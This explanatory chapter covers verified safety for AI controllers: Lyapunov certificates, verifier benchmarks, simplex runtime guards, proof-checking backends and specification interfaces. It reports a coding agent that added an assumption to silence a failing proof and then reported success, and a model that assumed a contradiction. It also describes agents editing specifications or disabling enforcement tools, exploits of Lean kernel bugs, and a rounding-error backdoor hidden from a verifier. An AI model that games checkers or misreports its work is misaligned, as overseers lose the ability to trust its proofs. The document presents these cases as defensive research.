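Stages that follow one another are easier to combine than systems that run at the same time. In the earlier example of two tanks with deviations x and y, each tank pumped half its deviation into the other, so the total deviation did not have to shrink. If the pipe passed on 40% of each deviation instead of 50%, the total would shrink by at least 10% an hour, and |x| + |y| would be a Lyapunov function for the pair. The tanks would then meet what control theorists call a small-gain condition, which requires each system to damp disturbances more strongly than the others amplify them. *Computing Lyapunov functions using deep neural networks* (2020) used this condition to identify systems whose Lyapunov function is a sum of simpler ones. Such a sum suits a neural network because the network can learn each part separately.

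Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, put the idea into the categorical framework that ARIA's theorists have been developing. Each component comes with an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about what others can observe of it. For a system that changes continuously, the certificate is a function φ of the state x that satisfies

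α(a) ≥ (rate of change of φ) + κ(φ(x))

Here a is the input, α(a) limits how much the input can disturb the system, and κ(φ(x)) is the rate at which φ would fall without the input. Connecting components reduces this decay, and the combined system is stable only if enough decay remains. Capucci and Myers call the reduction "slack" and prove that slacks add when engineers connect systems in several stages. Each component can therefore keep its own certificate, and only the wiring needs a new check.

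This result is about the mathematics of combining proofs. The paper contains no experiments, so it gives no system sizes or running times to compare with those of Giacobbe and colleagues. Capucci and Myers leave practical implementation to later work, along with the extension to supermartingale certificates, which the tank's owner would need.

### How large a network can be

The proof of the tank's bound needed a verifier that could establish how close u(x) is to −0.5x. ARIA's target for its languages was 100 million parameters. VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, is the best public evidence of how far verifiers are from handling that size.

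In the 2025 round, α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third among seven ranked tools. α,β-CROWN had by then won five years in a row. Ladner and colleagues held the 2026 round in Lisbon, again using standard file formats and rented machines that the organisers controlled. Kaulen and colleagues list the sizes of the networks in the 2025 round, and a selection of these shows why parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty.

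| Benchmark | What the network does | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | Classifies photographs | 138 million | Up to about 150,000 |
| cGAN | Generates a road image and estimates a distance from it | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| TLL Verify Bench | Computes artificial functions | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifies small images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
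| ViT | Classifies small images with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| safeNLP | Classifies sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| cersyve | Certifies control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |
| LSNC-ReLU | Stabilises a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 6 |

VGGNet16 exceeds ARIA's figure and has been available as a benchmark since 2022. But some of its problems allow only one pixel to change, which leaves almost the entire calculation fixed. A network can also be on the list without any tool having proved anything about it, since a tool that runs out of time scores zero. The two networks of nearly 70 million parameters have five inputs or fewer. In the lattice networks of TLL Verify Bench, many parameters are zeros that the designers added to fit a standard format.

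The last two benchmarks in the table are the closest to ARIA's purpose, because they concern the stability or safety of a controlled system. Their networks have at most about 4,000 parameters, and ARIA's target is about 25,000 times larger. A controller for a pump or a quadrotor may not need to be much larger than these networks, but the benchmarks do not show that verifiers can certify control by the kind of model that companies now use for general tasks.

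In safeNLP, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network uses them to decide, for example, whether the sentence asks a chatbot if it is human. Verifiers prove properties of the small network only. The language model is part of the trusted base, so the proof does not rule out errors in how it represents a sentence.

The competition also provides little information about certificates, because a tool that reports a proof doesn't have to supply any evidence for it. A tool that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, which anybody can test by running the network. If tools disagree, the organisers look for a valid counterexample and accept the proof if they find none. To catch unsound tools, one benchmark consists entirely of problems with hidden counterexamples, so any claimed proof reveals a bug.

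### Proving how well a model performs

Some research aims for weaker guarantees about models that are closer to language models. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what calculation a trained network performs internally.

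Running a model on every possible list would prove its accuracy, but there are 10²⁰ lists of ten numbers below 100. A researcher who understands how the model works can treat many lists together. For example, if part of the network gives more weight to larger numbers, a short calculation about that part covers all the lists in which the largest number exceeds the others by a clear margin. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general procedure, in which a program takes the model's parameters and a proposed explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. The bound holds even if the explanation is wrong, but a wrong explanation makes the bound weaker or the calculation longer, so these two properties of the proof also measure how good the explanation is.

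Such a bound guarantees average performance over a stated distribution of inputs. A model with a proven accuracy of 95% may fail on the other 5%, and nobody knows in advance which inputs those are. That would not satisfy the owner of a chemical plant, who cares about particular failures.

Gross and colleagues studied only one-layer transformers with no components other than attention, which combines information from different positions. The main obstacle they identify is "compounding structureless errors". An explanation never accounts for every detail of the parameters, and a worst-case proof must assume that the unexplained parts all cause errors in the harmful direction. Over several steps, these allowances add up until the bound is useless. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case allowances with estimates of what typically happens, but the result would no longer be a proof in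 the same sense.

### Models that prove their own answers

Another approach guarantees individual answers and leaves the model itself unverified. In the self-proving models that Amit and colleagues proposed in 2024, a trained model has to convince a fixed verifier that each answer is correct. Suppose a model claims that 21 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 105. It can add the equation

21 = 5 × 105 − 2 × 252

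To confirm that 21 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 105, a verifier checks that 21 divides both numbers and that 21 = 5 × 105 − 2 × 252. Any common divisor of 252 and 105 must also divide the right-hand side, so none can be larger than 21. These checks prove that the answer is correct even if the model found it by luck.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes guarantees that hold against every strategy a prover might use from those that limit only the average error over many tasks. A sound verifier provides the stronger kind, because it accepts a false answer with at most a small known probability, however the model behaves. Training improves how often the model can prove its correct answers, which is still an average.

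The guarantee depends on someone being able to write the verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that self-proving models and similar work rely on hand-crafted verifiers, and explores training the verifier too. A trained verifier could handle questions that nobody knows how to formalise, but its soundness would depend on how well it was trained. Neither kind of verifier helps much with the tank, because its owner needs to know about a whole day of corrections before the first one takes effect.

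### Guarding what nobody can verify

Critics argue that the computation needed for proofs will always grow faster than models do, and the theory supports them. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, describes neural network verification as NP-complete and slow. Its improvement to α,β-CROWN more than halved the running time for some Lyapunov problems. In the worst case, though, each additional undecided neuron doubles the number of cases, so halving the time makes room for only one more. The largest network in the 2025 competition was the one from 2022, while leading language models have many billions of parameters. Real problems are usually easier than the worst case, but nothing in the competition suggests that verifiers are catching up with the size of models.

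A system can be safe even if nobody has verified its largest component. Engineers developed the simplex architecture for this purpose in the 1990s. An advanced controller runs the system, and a switch hands control to a simpler backup before the system reaches a state from which the backup could not recover. The proof covers only the backup and the switch, so the advanced controller can be of any size.

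Suppose the waterworks wants a large AI system to run the pump when electricity is cheap, with the network u as its backup. If u takes over when the water is 12 centimetres from its target, V starts at 1.2² = 1.44, and the earlier formula limits the risk over the following 24 hours to

(1.44 + 0.56)/100 = 2%

A switch that relied on this certificate would have to intervene by 12 centimetres, which leaves the AI system very little freedom. With V = x⁴, the same limit would allow about 37 centimetres. The backup could in fact recover from almost a metre, so the quality of the certificate limits how useful the guarded system can be.

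Even the backup controller can be hard to verify. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) removed the need to verify it in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. The backup supplies a plan, and software checks at run time whether the advanced controller's next command, followed by that plan, would keep the system safe. If so, the system executes the command and keeps the plan in reserve. Otherwise, it follows the last plan that passed. Mehmood and colleagues proved that the design is safe and used it to prevent collisions among simulated F-16s controlled by neural networks, which sometimes produced unsafe commands.

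This moves the work from design time to run time, where the software must finish its check before the next command is due. It also makes the world model more important, because an advanced controller that is much more capable than its designers could steer towards states that the model describes badly, and the switch would not detect the problem. When several guarded systems affect one another, each switch has to rely on assumptions about the other systems. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) handles this with assume-guarantee contracts, much as Capucci and Myers do for Lyapunov functions.

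For pumps, aircraft and power equipment, the reply largely answers the objection about cost, since engineers can often say which states are recoverable and what a backup should do, such as returning water to its proper level. The reply works less well where no safe fallback exists. For example, a backup can't withdraw misleading medical advice that a patient has already followed.

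## Backends: storing and checking models and proofs

The tank's certificate covers one network, one distribution of disturbances and one specification, and a change to any of them can invalidate it. A backend stores these objects, records their versions and checks the proofs that connect them. ARIA expects AI agents to do most of the writing, so the backend also has to handle submissions from untrusted systems.

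### Untrusted search, trusted checking

One step in the tank's proof says that V = x² rises on average by at most c = 7/300, or about 0.0233, an hour. An AI system might have spent a week looking for a way to prove this, but all it has to submit is one line:

7/300 − (−0.75x² + 0.1|x| + 0.02) = 0.75(|x| − 1/15)²

The expression in brackets is the largest average rise that the network's behaviour allows. The checker multiplies out the right-hand side and confirms that the two sides are equal. A square is never negative, so the rise never exceeds 7/300. If the AI system had submitted a wrong number instead of 1/15, the two sides would differ and the checker would reject the line. The check does not depend on how the system found the number. Lines like this one are called certificates of positivity.

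In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro base a case for controlling very capable AI on this asymmetry. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, and that people can validate a safety proof whether or not the AI that wrote it is aligned. They are right about mathematics, but a checker is a program, and a bug can make it accept a false claim. Training that rewards an AI system for accepted proofs also rewards it for finding such bugs.

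AI systems can get a proof past a checker by adding unjustified assumptions. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) cites a coding agent that added an assumption to silence the failing parts of a proof, then reported success. A model in an academic project learned to assume a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved.

The checker's verdict on the tank therefore depends on several things that the proof doesn't establish:

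- The axioms, which the checker accepts without proof. If an agent adds "u stays within 0.1 of −0.5x" as an axiom, every later step is valid whatever the network does.
- The kernel, the small core that checks each step.
- The translation into the formal language. If someone thinking in centimetres writes the failure condition as |x| ≥ 100, the proof is about a tank that fails at ten metres.
- The compiler and the libraries that turn the checker's source code into a running program.
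- The hardware, which can get arithmetic wrong, as the first Pentium did.

### The backend ARIA asked for in 2025

In February 2025 ARIA invited proposals for a "professional-grade" implementation of the theorists' languages. Work was due to start that June and last 27 months. After the first 12 months, ARIA would decide whether each backend team should continue, based on how well it had worked out the theorists' requirements. This was an awkward test because the theorists had still not delivered their reference definition when those 12 months ended.

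The main request was for version control for world models and specifications. As programmers already do with source code, people could record every change, work on separate branches and merge the results. For the tank, version control would record which certificate belongs to which network, so that nobody quotes last month's 1.56% for this month's controller, but someone would still have to decide which branch to use to run the pump.

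Type checking catches some mistakes before anyone looks for a proof. It rejects expressions that combine things of the wrong kind, such as one that feeds a temperature into a network whose input should be a water level. If the types include units, it can also catch mix-ups between centimetres and decimetres. But authors have to declare a type for everything, and a strict type system will reject some models that make sense.

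ARIA wanted the backend to check many kinds of proof. Its list included Alethe files, branch-and-bound trees, neural barrier certificates, certificates of positivity, a logic for comparing two probabilistic programs, and a connection to the proof assistant Lean. The tank alone could use three of these: a branch-and-bound tree for the network, a certificate of positivity for the rise in V, and Lean for the gambler's argument. But each format needs its own checker, and a single unsound checker could lead the backend to accept a false claim. The results must also be compatible, so the program that checks the tree and the program that uses the result must define "within 0.1" the same way.

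A proof checker doesn't protect against an agent that can edit the specification. An agent that can't get its network below a 2% limit could raise the limit to 3%. ARIA therefore asked for permissions based on capabilities, which are tokens that each allow a particular action on a particular object. The agent that retrains the network would have a token for writing networks but none for writing limits.

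Philipp built a system that shows how difficult it is to stop AI agents from changing the specifications they work from. Agents write all of the system's code and proofs, and once reviewers have approved a specification, the system blocks changes by the agents that work from it. In a test with planted defects, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that enforce the rules had six gaps, which Philipp then fixed. Those tools still run under the agents' own operating-system account, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed. The restrictions also slow down legitimate work, because an agent that finds a specification unworkable can only report the problem and wait.

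ARIA wanted failed proofs to produce counterexamples and error messages, which would help an AI agent with its next attempt. But a counterexample can be as hard to find as a proof, and none exists if the controller is safe.

ARIA also suggested that the backend might turn a verified network and its backup controller into a deployable program, with high assurance that the program computes exactly the function in the proof. ARIA required open-source licences for all of this software. In its long-term vision, many parties would use the platform to verify that AI systems comply with internationally agreed norms, and they would have little reason to rely on a checker they couldn't inspect.

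### Rechecking one lemma

Suppose an engineer retrains the tank's network to save electricity. The old network stayed within 0.1 of −0.5x, but the new one stays only within 0.2. The backend doesn't have to check the whole proof again if it has stored the proof in a general form. Let δ be the network's largest distance from −0.5x, and σ the standard deviation of the disturbance. The calculation from the original certificate then gives an average hourly rise in V of at most

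c = 4δ²/3 + σ²

and putting this into the gambler's bound, (1 + 24c)/100, gives

P(|x| ≥ 10 at some hour up to 24) ≤ (1 + 32δ² + 24σ²)/100

This formula holds for every δ and σ, so retraining doesn't affect it. Only the lemma about the network, which gives the value of δ, needs a new proof. That is the expensive part for a large network, because a verifier has to examine the network itself. For the new network, the verifier proves that δ = 0.2 and the backend puts this into the formula:

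(1 + 1.28 + 0.24)/100 = 2.52%

The bound is above 2%, so the backend rejects the new network as the tank's controller. It keeps the general formula and the new lemma, which are both correct, and the old network still runs the pump.

A good error message would also include the maximum δ, about 0.154. The agent could then retrain the network to meet that limit or look for a better certificate. With V = x⁴ instead of x², the bound for the new network is only about 0.013%, so the backend would accept the same network on the second attempt.

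If the engineer corrects the disturbance instead, the backend can reuse the lemma about the network and only has to redo the arithmetic. Raising σ to 0.12 with the old network gives a bound of 1.67%.

To save work in this way, the backend has to track what each result depends on. If it loses the link between the lemma and the particular network, the 1.56% could stay on record for a network to which it doesn't apply. This bookkeeping is therefore part of the trusted base, unless someone periodically rebuilds everything from scratch. In Philipp's system, a separate agent does this rebuild before any new work goes in, which is safer but saves less time.

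### A backend for AI agents

ARIA's 2026 thesis notes that today's proof software was designed for people. It predicts that many AI agents will work in parallel on proofs that may be several orders of magnitude larger than any so far.

ARIA's first proposal is to store programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects instead of text. The tank's update rule, for example, would be stored as a sum of three terms, one of which links to the network u. An agent could then find exactly the models that use this network, whereas a text search for "u" would also match every "pump". But editors, search tools and review tools made for text would need to be replaced. Language models have also learned mainly from text, and ARIA gives no evidence that they work better with structured objects.

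The thesis also makes proof checking part of writing to the database. Ordinary databases already refuse some entries, such as a second customer with the same account number. ARIA's backend could refuse a theorem without a valid proof, so every stored theorem would be true if the checker and its axioms are sound. If the rule applied everywhere, agents could not store unfinished work. ARIA therefore says only that writes "can be" conditional on proofs, and it wants to keep failed branches as a record. The waterworks might require proofs only for the branch that runs the pump.

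ARIA wants many proofs, or parts of one proof, to be checked at once, because agents would otherwise have to queue for a single kernel. Philipp's checker does the latter for SAT proofs. A SAT solver decides whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold, and a proof that they can't is a list of steps, each of which follows from earlier ones. The checker examines many steps at once and relies on a machine-checked theorem that these separate results together verify the whole proof. It is as fast as the best unverified checker on one processor thread and faster on eight. But it goes back to examining one step at a time if a proof contains anything other than simple steps.

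Finally, each agent would read and write its own local copy of the database, and the copies would exchange changes later. Agents wouldn't have to wait for one another or for a network connection. The difficulty is that two changes can each be acceptable but break the specification together:

| Change | δ | σ | Risk bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent retrains the network | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.96% | Accepted in its own copy |
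| Another corrects the disturbance | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.67% | Accepted in its own copy |
| Both changes after merging | 0.15 | 0.12 | 2.07% | Refused |

Version control for text would find no conflict here if the two numbers were in different files. ARIA wants the backend to identify the violated constraint, here the 2% limit. The backend can do this only when the copies are merged, so a pump that took its controller from either local copy would rely on a proof that omits the other agent's change.

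### Tools that exist

CatColab, a modelling tool on ARIA's reading list, already provides some of the structured storage and type checking that ARIA wants from this backend. It comes from the Topos Institute, a research organisation for applied category theory. Users first choose a kind of model, such as a Petri net or a causal loop diagram, which determines what parts the model can have and how they can connect. Several people can then edit the model together in a web browser. But CatColab is designed for conceptual modelling, which is very different from checking a bound like the tank's.

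HASH, a software company that leads ARIA's interface area, wrote in May 2026 that the features in the new thesis "closely track" tools it had been building for years. It has released a database that records how data change over time and where they came from, and it is developing a browser-based editor and simulator for Petri nets. HASH is describing its own products here, and its account includes no measurements of proof checking.

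Zeroth Research, a non-profit in Birmingham, is developing software to work out which conditions a certificate must satisfy and then check that it satisfies them, including for physical systems that involve chance. The tank's owner could use such a tool. The project page, Manifund's *Developing the software infrastructure to make AI systems safe, with formal guarantees*, lists £1,168,007 from ARIA. The team includes Mirco Giacobbe, who co-wrote the work on neural model checking, and it has partners at FBK, a research institute in Trento, Italy. The page describes the software as a goal, and the evidence for the approach so far comes from the team's earlier papers.

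Lean 4, a programming language and proof assistant, is much more mature. *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes a small trusted kernel and proofs that users can export and check with other programs. Most of the rest of Lean only helps people write proofs, so mistakes there should not cause Lean to accept a false theorem. ARIA asked for a connection to Lean's language server, a program that reports after every edit which errors remain and what is left to prove. AI agents can use these reports as people do. Lean users still write their proofs in text files, so Lean provides a checker for ARIA's backend but not the structured storage.

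### When checkers accept false claims

In July 2026, Lean and nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs, both accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Ramana Kumar had produced the disproof with help from AI, and it exploited a bug in how Lean's kernel handled certain data type definitions. Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' account. Three days after Kumar published the disproof, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug, and the developers had a fix within an hour.

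According to *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), release notes from Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both the kernel bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda, a second checker. Nanoda didn't have the kernel bug, so without its own bug it should have caught the error. Independent checkers protect well against accidents, because two programs seldom make the same mistake by chance, but less well against someone who looks for a mistake in each.

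AI systems had begun to look. Patrick Hulin found another kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, although Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) notes that it didn't affect people who used the recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs. In August Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) fixed several more problems, in different parts of the trusted base:

- To save time, the kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons between expressions and combined them. Its answer to a new comparison could then depend on what it had compared before, and a carefully built proof could use this to derive a contradiction. OpenAI's internal models found the bug, and nanoda rejected the resulting proofs.
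- The kernel sometimes misjudged whether an expression was a proposition. Nanoda also accepted the false proof that exploited this.
- On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a counter in Lean's runtime software could overflow and corrupt the kernel's memory. An attacker could have turned this into a false proof.
- Older versions of an arithmetic library that Lean uses gave wrong results in rare cases.

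The bug in the stored comparisons matters for ARIA's design because a backend that reuses old results without rechecking them can fail in a similar way.

A proof checker can accept a false proof even when its kernel has no bug. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents one that exploits a fault in a library function for cutting up strings of text. Lean's native_decide command settles a question by running compiled code and accepting the answer, so anyone who relies on it adds the compiler and many library functions to the trusted base.

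The developers have fixed these bugs, and Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes a September release that focused on the kernel and added more defensive checks. Lean FRO's *Lean Kernel Arena* now runs many independent checkers on shared tests. In a round still in progress in November, nanoda took 16 minutes and the official kernel about 34, so running a second checker adds little time. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

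The quick repairs are encouraging, but the Collatz disproof was easy to suspect because a real one would have astonished mathematicians. If someone had used the same bug to prove that the tank's risk was below 2%, nobody would have been surprised, and the error might have gone unnoticed.

Another weakness of many neural network verifiers is that they use rounded arithmetic. In the number format that most computers use, 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶, so (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Suppose someone adds 30 times this quantity to the output of the tank's network. A verifier that adds in the first order checks the usual safe controller, while a pump computer that uses the second order raises the water by an extra three metres. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues used rounding errors to hide a backdoor in a network from a verifier that was supposed to be exact. Small random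 changes to the network's weights blocked that attack, but the researchers expected that others were possible.

VNN-COMP doesn't require tools to provide evidence for the proofs they claim, but Marabou has been able to since 2022. For each case in its search, it gives multipliers that combine the inequalities into a contradiction, as in the tank's SMT example. A separate checker can then redo the sums in exact arithmetic, so a rounding error in Marabou's search can't make a false claim pass.

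Philipp applied the same principle to the solvers used in ordinary software verification. Verus, which verifies Rust programs, normally accepts a program if the solver z3 reports that no violation is possible. Philipp extended z3 to produce a certificate each time, and verified checkers accepted the certificates for all 3,726 questions from 20 software packages. The packages were Philipp's own examples and the checkers themselves, so the result may not carry over to large commercial programs.

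The work also exposed soundness defects in five solvers, including z3, and in three existing proof checkers. The verification of one of the new checkers did not at first cover the decision to print "verified". In a test, a version with two commands swapped passed verification but printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. Philipp has since extended the verification to cover that decision.

One of the five solvers produced valid proofs about a different problem from the one in its input. A kernel can't detect this error, because every step of such a proof is correct. Someone has to compare the proved statement with the user's question to find it.

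## Interfaces: how people write and review specifications

Once software checks the proofs, people no longer have to follow them, but they still have to judge the specification and the assumptions. Every later check takes both as given, so none will catch a mistake in either.

Suppose the tank's owner wants to leave the waterworks empty over a weekend, and asks an AI assistant for "at most a 2% chance of trouble while we're away". The assistant writes the usual formula:

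P(|x| ≥ 10 at some hour up to 24) ≤ 0.02

The tank's certificate gives a bound of 1.56% for 24 hours, so the checker accepts it. But Saturday and Sunday together have 48 hours, for which the same certificate gives

(1 + 48 × 0.0233)/100 = 2.12%

That is over the limit. The certificate is good enough for only 42 hours, which end at six on Sunday evening.

The network itself isn't at fault, since a certificate with V(x) = x⁴ would bound the weekend's risk at about 0.011%, but nobody will look for one while the tools report success. With a worse controller, leaving out a day could lead to real damage. Suppose the pump stands idle and the tank leaks three centimetres an hour. After 24 hours the water is 62 centimetres too low, which still satisfies the formula, but by one o'clock on Sunday afternoon it is more than a metre too low.

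### Six tasks for an interface

ARIA divides the interface work into six tasks. They differ in what the person works on and what the tool has to show.

| Task | What the person works on | What the tool has to show | For the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoring | World models and specifications | The formal version beside the informal one, as text or as a diagram | The formula next to the owner's request |
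| Elicitation | Goals and assumptions that nobody has written down, or that several people each know in part | Questions that bring them out | "When will somebody next look at the tank?" |
| Auditing | The specification and assumptions behind a certificate | Edge cases, counterexamples, hidden assumptions | A flood on Sunday that the formula allows |
| Oversight of many agents | The history of the agents' work | Which decisions need a person, and where each one came from | Who chose 24 hours, and on what grounds |
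| Iteration | Models, specifications and guarantees that have to change | What each change invalidates | The 1.56% lapses when 24 becomes 48 |
| Run-time monitoring | The running system | Readings that don't fit the world model | A steady loss of water |

Oversight depends on separating changes a verifier can check from those that need human review. In the earlier example of two agents whose changes broke the 2% limit only after merging, one had retrained the network and the other had raised the standard deviation of the disturbance from 0.10 to 0.12. A verifier can confirm every property of the new network that the proof relies on, so nobody has to inspect the network. Whether 0.12 is right depends on measurements at the waterworks, so someone who knows the tank should look at that change first. Any edit to the 2% or the 24 hours needs the same review.

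Owners need clear failure messages to revise a specification. If the owner corrects 24 to 48, the backend rejects the certificate. An owner who sees only the rejection may replace a good controller, or raise the limit to 2.2% to clear the message. The tool should distinguish "this proof gives too weak a bound" from "this controller breaks the limit". The second message requires separate evidence, such as a proof that the risk is at least 2%.

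### Formulas that compile and mean something else

Autoformalisation is the translation of ordinary language into formal statements by machine. A type checker can confirm that the result is well formed. Whether the result is faithful, meaning that it expresses what the person meant, is a separate matter. Each of these attempts at the owner's request is well formed:

| Formula | What it lets through |
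|---|---|
| P(\|x\| ≥ 10 at hour 48) ≤ 0.02 | A flood on Saturday that has drained away by the end of Sunday |
| P(x ≥ 10 at some hour up to 48) ≤ 0.02 | A tank that runs a metre too low |
| P(\|x\| ≥ 10 at hour t) ≤ 0.02, for each t up to 48 | A total risk of up to 96%, made up of 2% for each hour |
| P(\|x\| ≥ 10 at some hour up to 24) ≤ 0.02 | Anything that happens on Sunday |

In *Intent Formalization*, Microsoft researcher Lahiri (2026) distinguishes autoformalisation, which aims at full fidelity to a complete text, from intent formalisation, which deals with the more common case where the request itself is incomplete. For example, a user who asks to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 may want to keep a single 2 or drop both, and a language model will pick whichever reading looks more likely.

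"While we're away" is incomplete in the same way. If the staff leave at six on Friday evening and return at eight on Monday morning, the tank is unattended for 62 hours and the bound is 2.45%. The owner could mean 48 hours or 62, so the assistant has to ask.

Translation into a formal language is easier to check when a complete prose text exists. Lahiri describes 3DGen, a system in which several AI agents translate the prose of internet standards into a formal language for data formats. A compiler then produces programs that provably read data in the specified format. The system has handled 20 standard formats. The proof covers only the step from the formal description to the program. For the translation from prose, 3DGen generates tests and uses the results to refine the formal description.

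For everyday code the results are more modest. In one experiment, language models wrote postconditions, which are conditions that a program's output must satisfy, for software in Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects. The postconditions looked like specifications but caught only one bug in eight. Some of those were bugs that Daikon, an older tool that infers such conditions from program runs, had missed. The models were GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and GPT-4's conditions were substantially better than GPT-3.5's, so current models may well do better still.

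### Testing a specification against intent

Engineers can test a program against its specification, but they have no similar reference for testing the specification itself, because only the user knows what the user wants. Lahiri proposes testing it against examples the user has already judged. A good specification should accept the behaviour the user approves of (which Lahiri calls soundness) and reject altered versions of it (completeness). Software can measure both properties before anyone has written the program. Soundness here means something different from the soundness of a checker.

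The same test works on the tank if we ignore the 2% and ask only which runs count as failures. Suppose the owner approves a 48-hour run in which the water stays within ten centimetres of its target, and the 24-hour formula also counts it as safe. Software then makes 48 altered copies, each with the level more than a metre off target in a different hour. The formula rejects the 24 copies that go wrong on Saturday but accepts the 24 that go wrong on Sunday. It therefore scores only 50%, and the accepted copies show that it doesn't cover Sunday.

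If the example run had been 24 hours long, the formula would have scored 100%. An engineer who thinks the owner meant a single day will probably supply a run of that length, so the test is most useful when the owner supplies the examples.

Experts can miss faults that this method finds. GPT-4 wrote a specification in Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, for a function that returns the common elements of two lists. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and the result to contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an empty list satisfies both conditions whatever the inputs are. Replacing "only if" with "if and only if", a one-symbol change in Dafny, fixed the fault. The same evaluation found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that human labellers had missed. Lahiri gives these counts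 without a total, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

Lahiri also reports a controlled study of TiCoder, a tool that involves the user while a language model writes code. The model produces several candidate programs and several tests, and TiCoder looks for tests that some candidates pass and others fail. For a request to find the shared elements of two lists, the user might have to decide whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. The user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined", and TiCoder discards the programs that don't fit the answer. The 15 professional developers in the study judged AI-written code correctly 40% of the time without the tool and 84% of the time with it. They also reported a lower mental load with TiCoder, and most preferred to work this way.

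The effect is large, but the study was small, used benchmark problems, and was co-authored by Lahiri. The developers were also judging concrete examples, so their success doesn't show that they could have read a formula with "for all" and "there exists" in it, or a theorem in Lean. Lahiri includes plain-language explanations of formal properties in a design space that is still "largely unexplored". More evidence about working users may come from Elle O'Brien at the University of Michigan, who won a grant in June 2026 to study how scientists and software engineers use specifications with AI agents (Hindi, 2026, *Can AI help scientists write code they can trust?*).

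How people phrase their requests also matters. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) compares specifications that people wrote for a human with ones they wrote for an AI. It likens one participant's instructions for a human to a compass because they focused on high-level goals. The version for the AI was, as the title suggests, more like a track to follow. If the tank's owner writes like that, the assistant may receive exact instructions about hourly readings but never learn that the building will be empty until Monday, the fact that would have exposed the error.

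### Finding the missing day

The owner could review a specification by looking at a sample run, a paraphrase of the formula, or a counterexample. In 2025, ARIA asked for interfaces that let people review proven guarantees alongside sample runs and revise specifications in response to counterexamples.

A plot of a sample run shows the tank's level starting ten centimetres above the target and settling close to it within a few hours. This is rightly reassuring, because the network works, and even a million simulated weekends would almost certainly contain no failure. The only clue to the mistake in the specification is that the curve stops before Sunday. The owner may not notice this if the axis runs from 0 to 24, but it is much easier to see if the axis runs from midnight on Friday to midnight on Saturday.

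A paraphrase can state the error: "The chance that the water gets a metre or more off target within 24 hours is at most 2%." An owner who reads carefully will object. But a language model that has seen the whole conversation may repeat the owner's phrase "over the weekend" instead of writing "within 24 hours", which hides the error. Generating the paraphrase from the formula alone is safer. A simple program that replaces each symbol with a fixed phrase would write clumsy English, but it would always include the 24-hour limit.

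An ordinary search for counterexamples finds nothing, because the network satisfies the formula. The useful example is a run that the formula accepts but the owner would reject, such as one in which the leaking tank's level stays within a metre all Saturday and leaves that range on Sunday afternoon. The owner would immediately recognise this as trouble. The tool can find such a run with TiCoder's method, by comparing a 24-hour version of the formula with a 48-hour version to find a case where they differ. This works only if someone or something has already proposed the 48-hour version.

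However, one run can't test the 2% limit, because a probability limit allows some bad weekends. To judge it, the owner needs a yearly figure, as with the daily limit. A 2% risk every weekend gives about a 65% chance of at least one failure in a year, so the limit may be wrong even after the hours are right.

### Tools in development

HASH, the company that leads ARIA's interface area, is developing an interface called UHURA for people who are not mathematicians. Its founder, Dei Vilkinsons, says in an interview (ARIA, *HASH*, 2026) that the hard part is finding the right level of detail. A supply chain charted as ten steps may actually have fifty, with twenty branches and several emergency procedures. A manager who sees all of that will miss what matters, but an engineer needs more than the ten steps to check the model.

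ARIA reports that HASH interviewed more than 80 professionals before building its mathematical models for a related project on medicine supply chains. Vilkinsons told ARIA that most of the important factors turned out to be unstated. His colleague Ciaran Morinan added that people could talk for some time before discovering that they meant completely different things by "model" or "specification". This supports ARIA's decision to treat elicitation as a separate task, because a translator can't accurately translate requirements that nobody has stated.

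HASH's *Brunch* (2026), an open-source tool, tries to automate such an interview. A language model starts with the user's rough project idea, asks about background, design, requirements and acceptance criteria, and records the answers as a structured specification. The specification still needs further work to become a formula that a checker can use. HASH describes the software as immature and suitable only for experiments.

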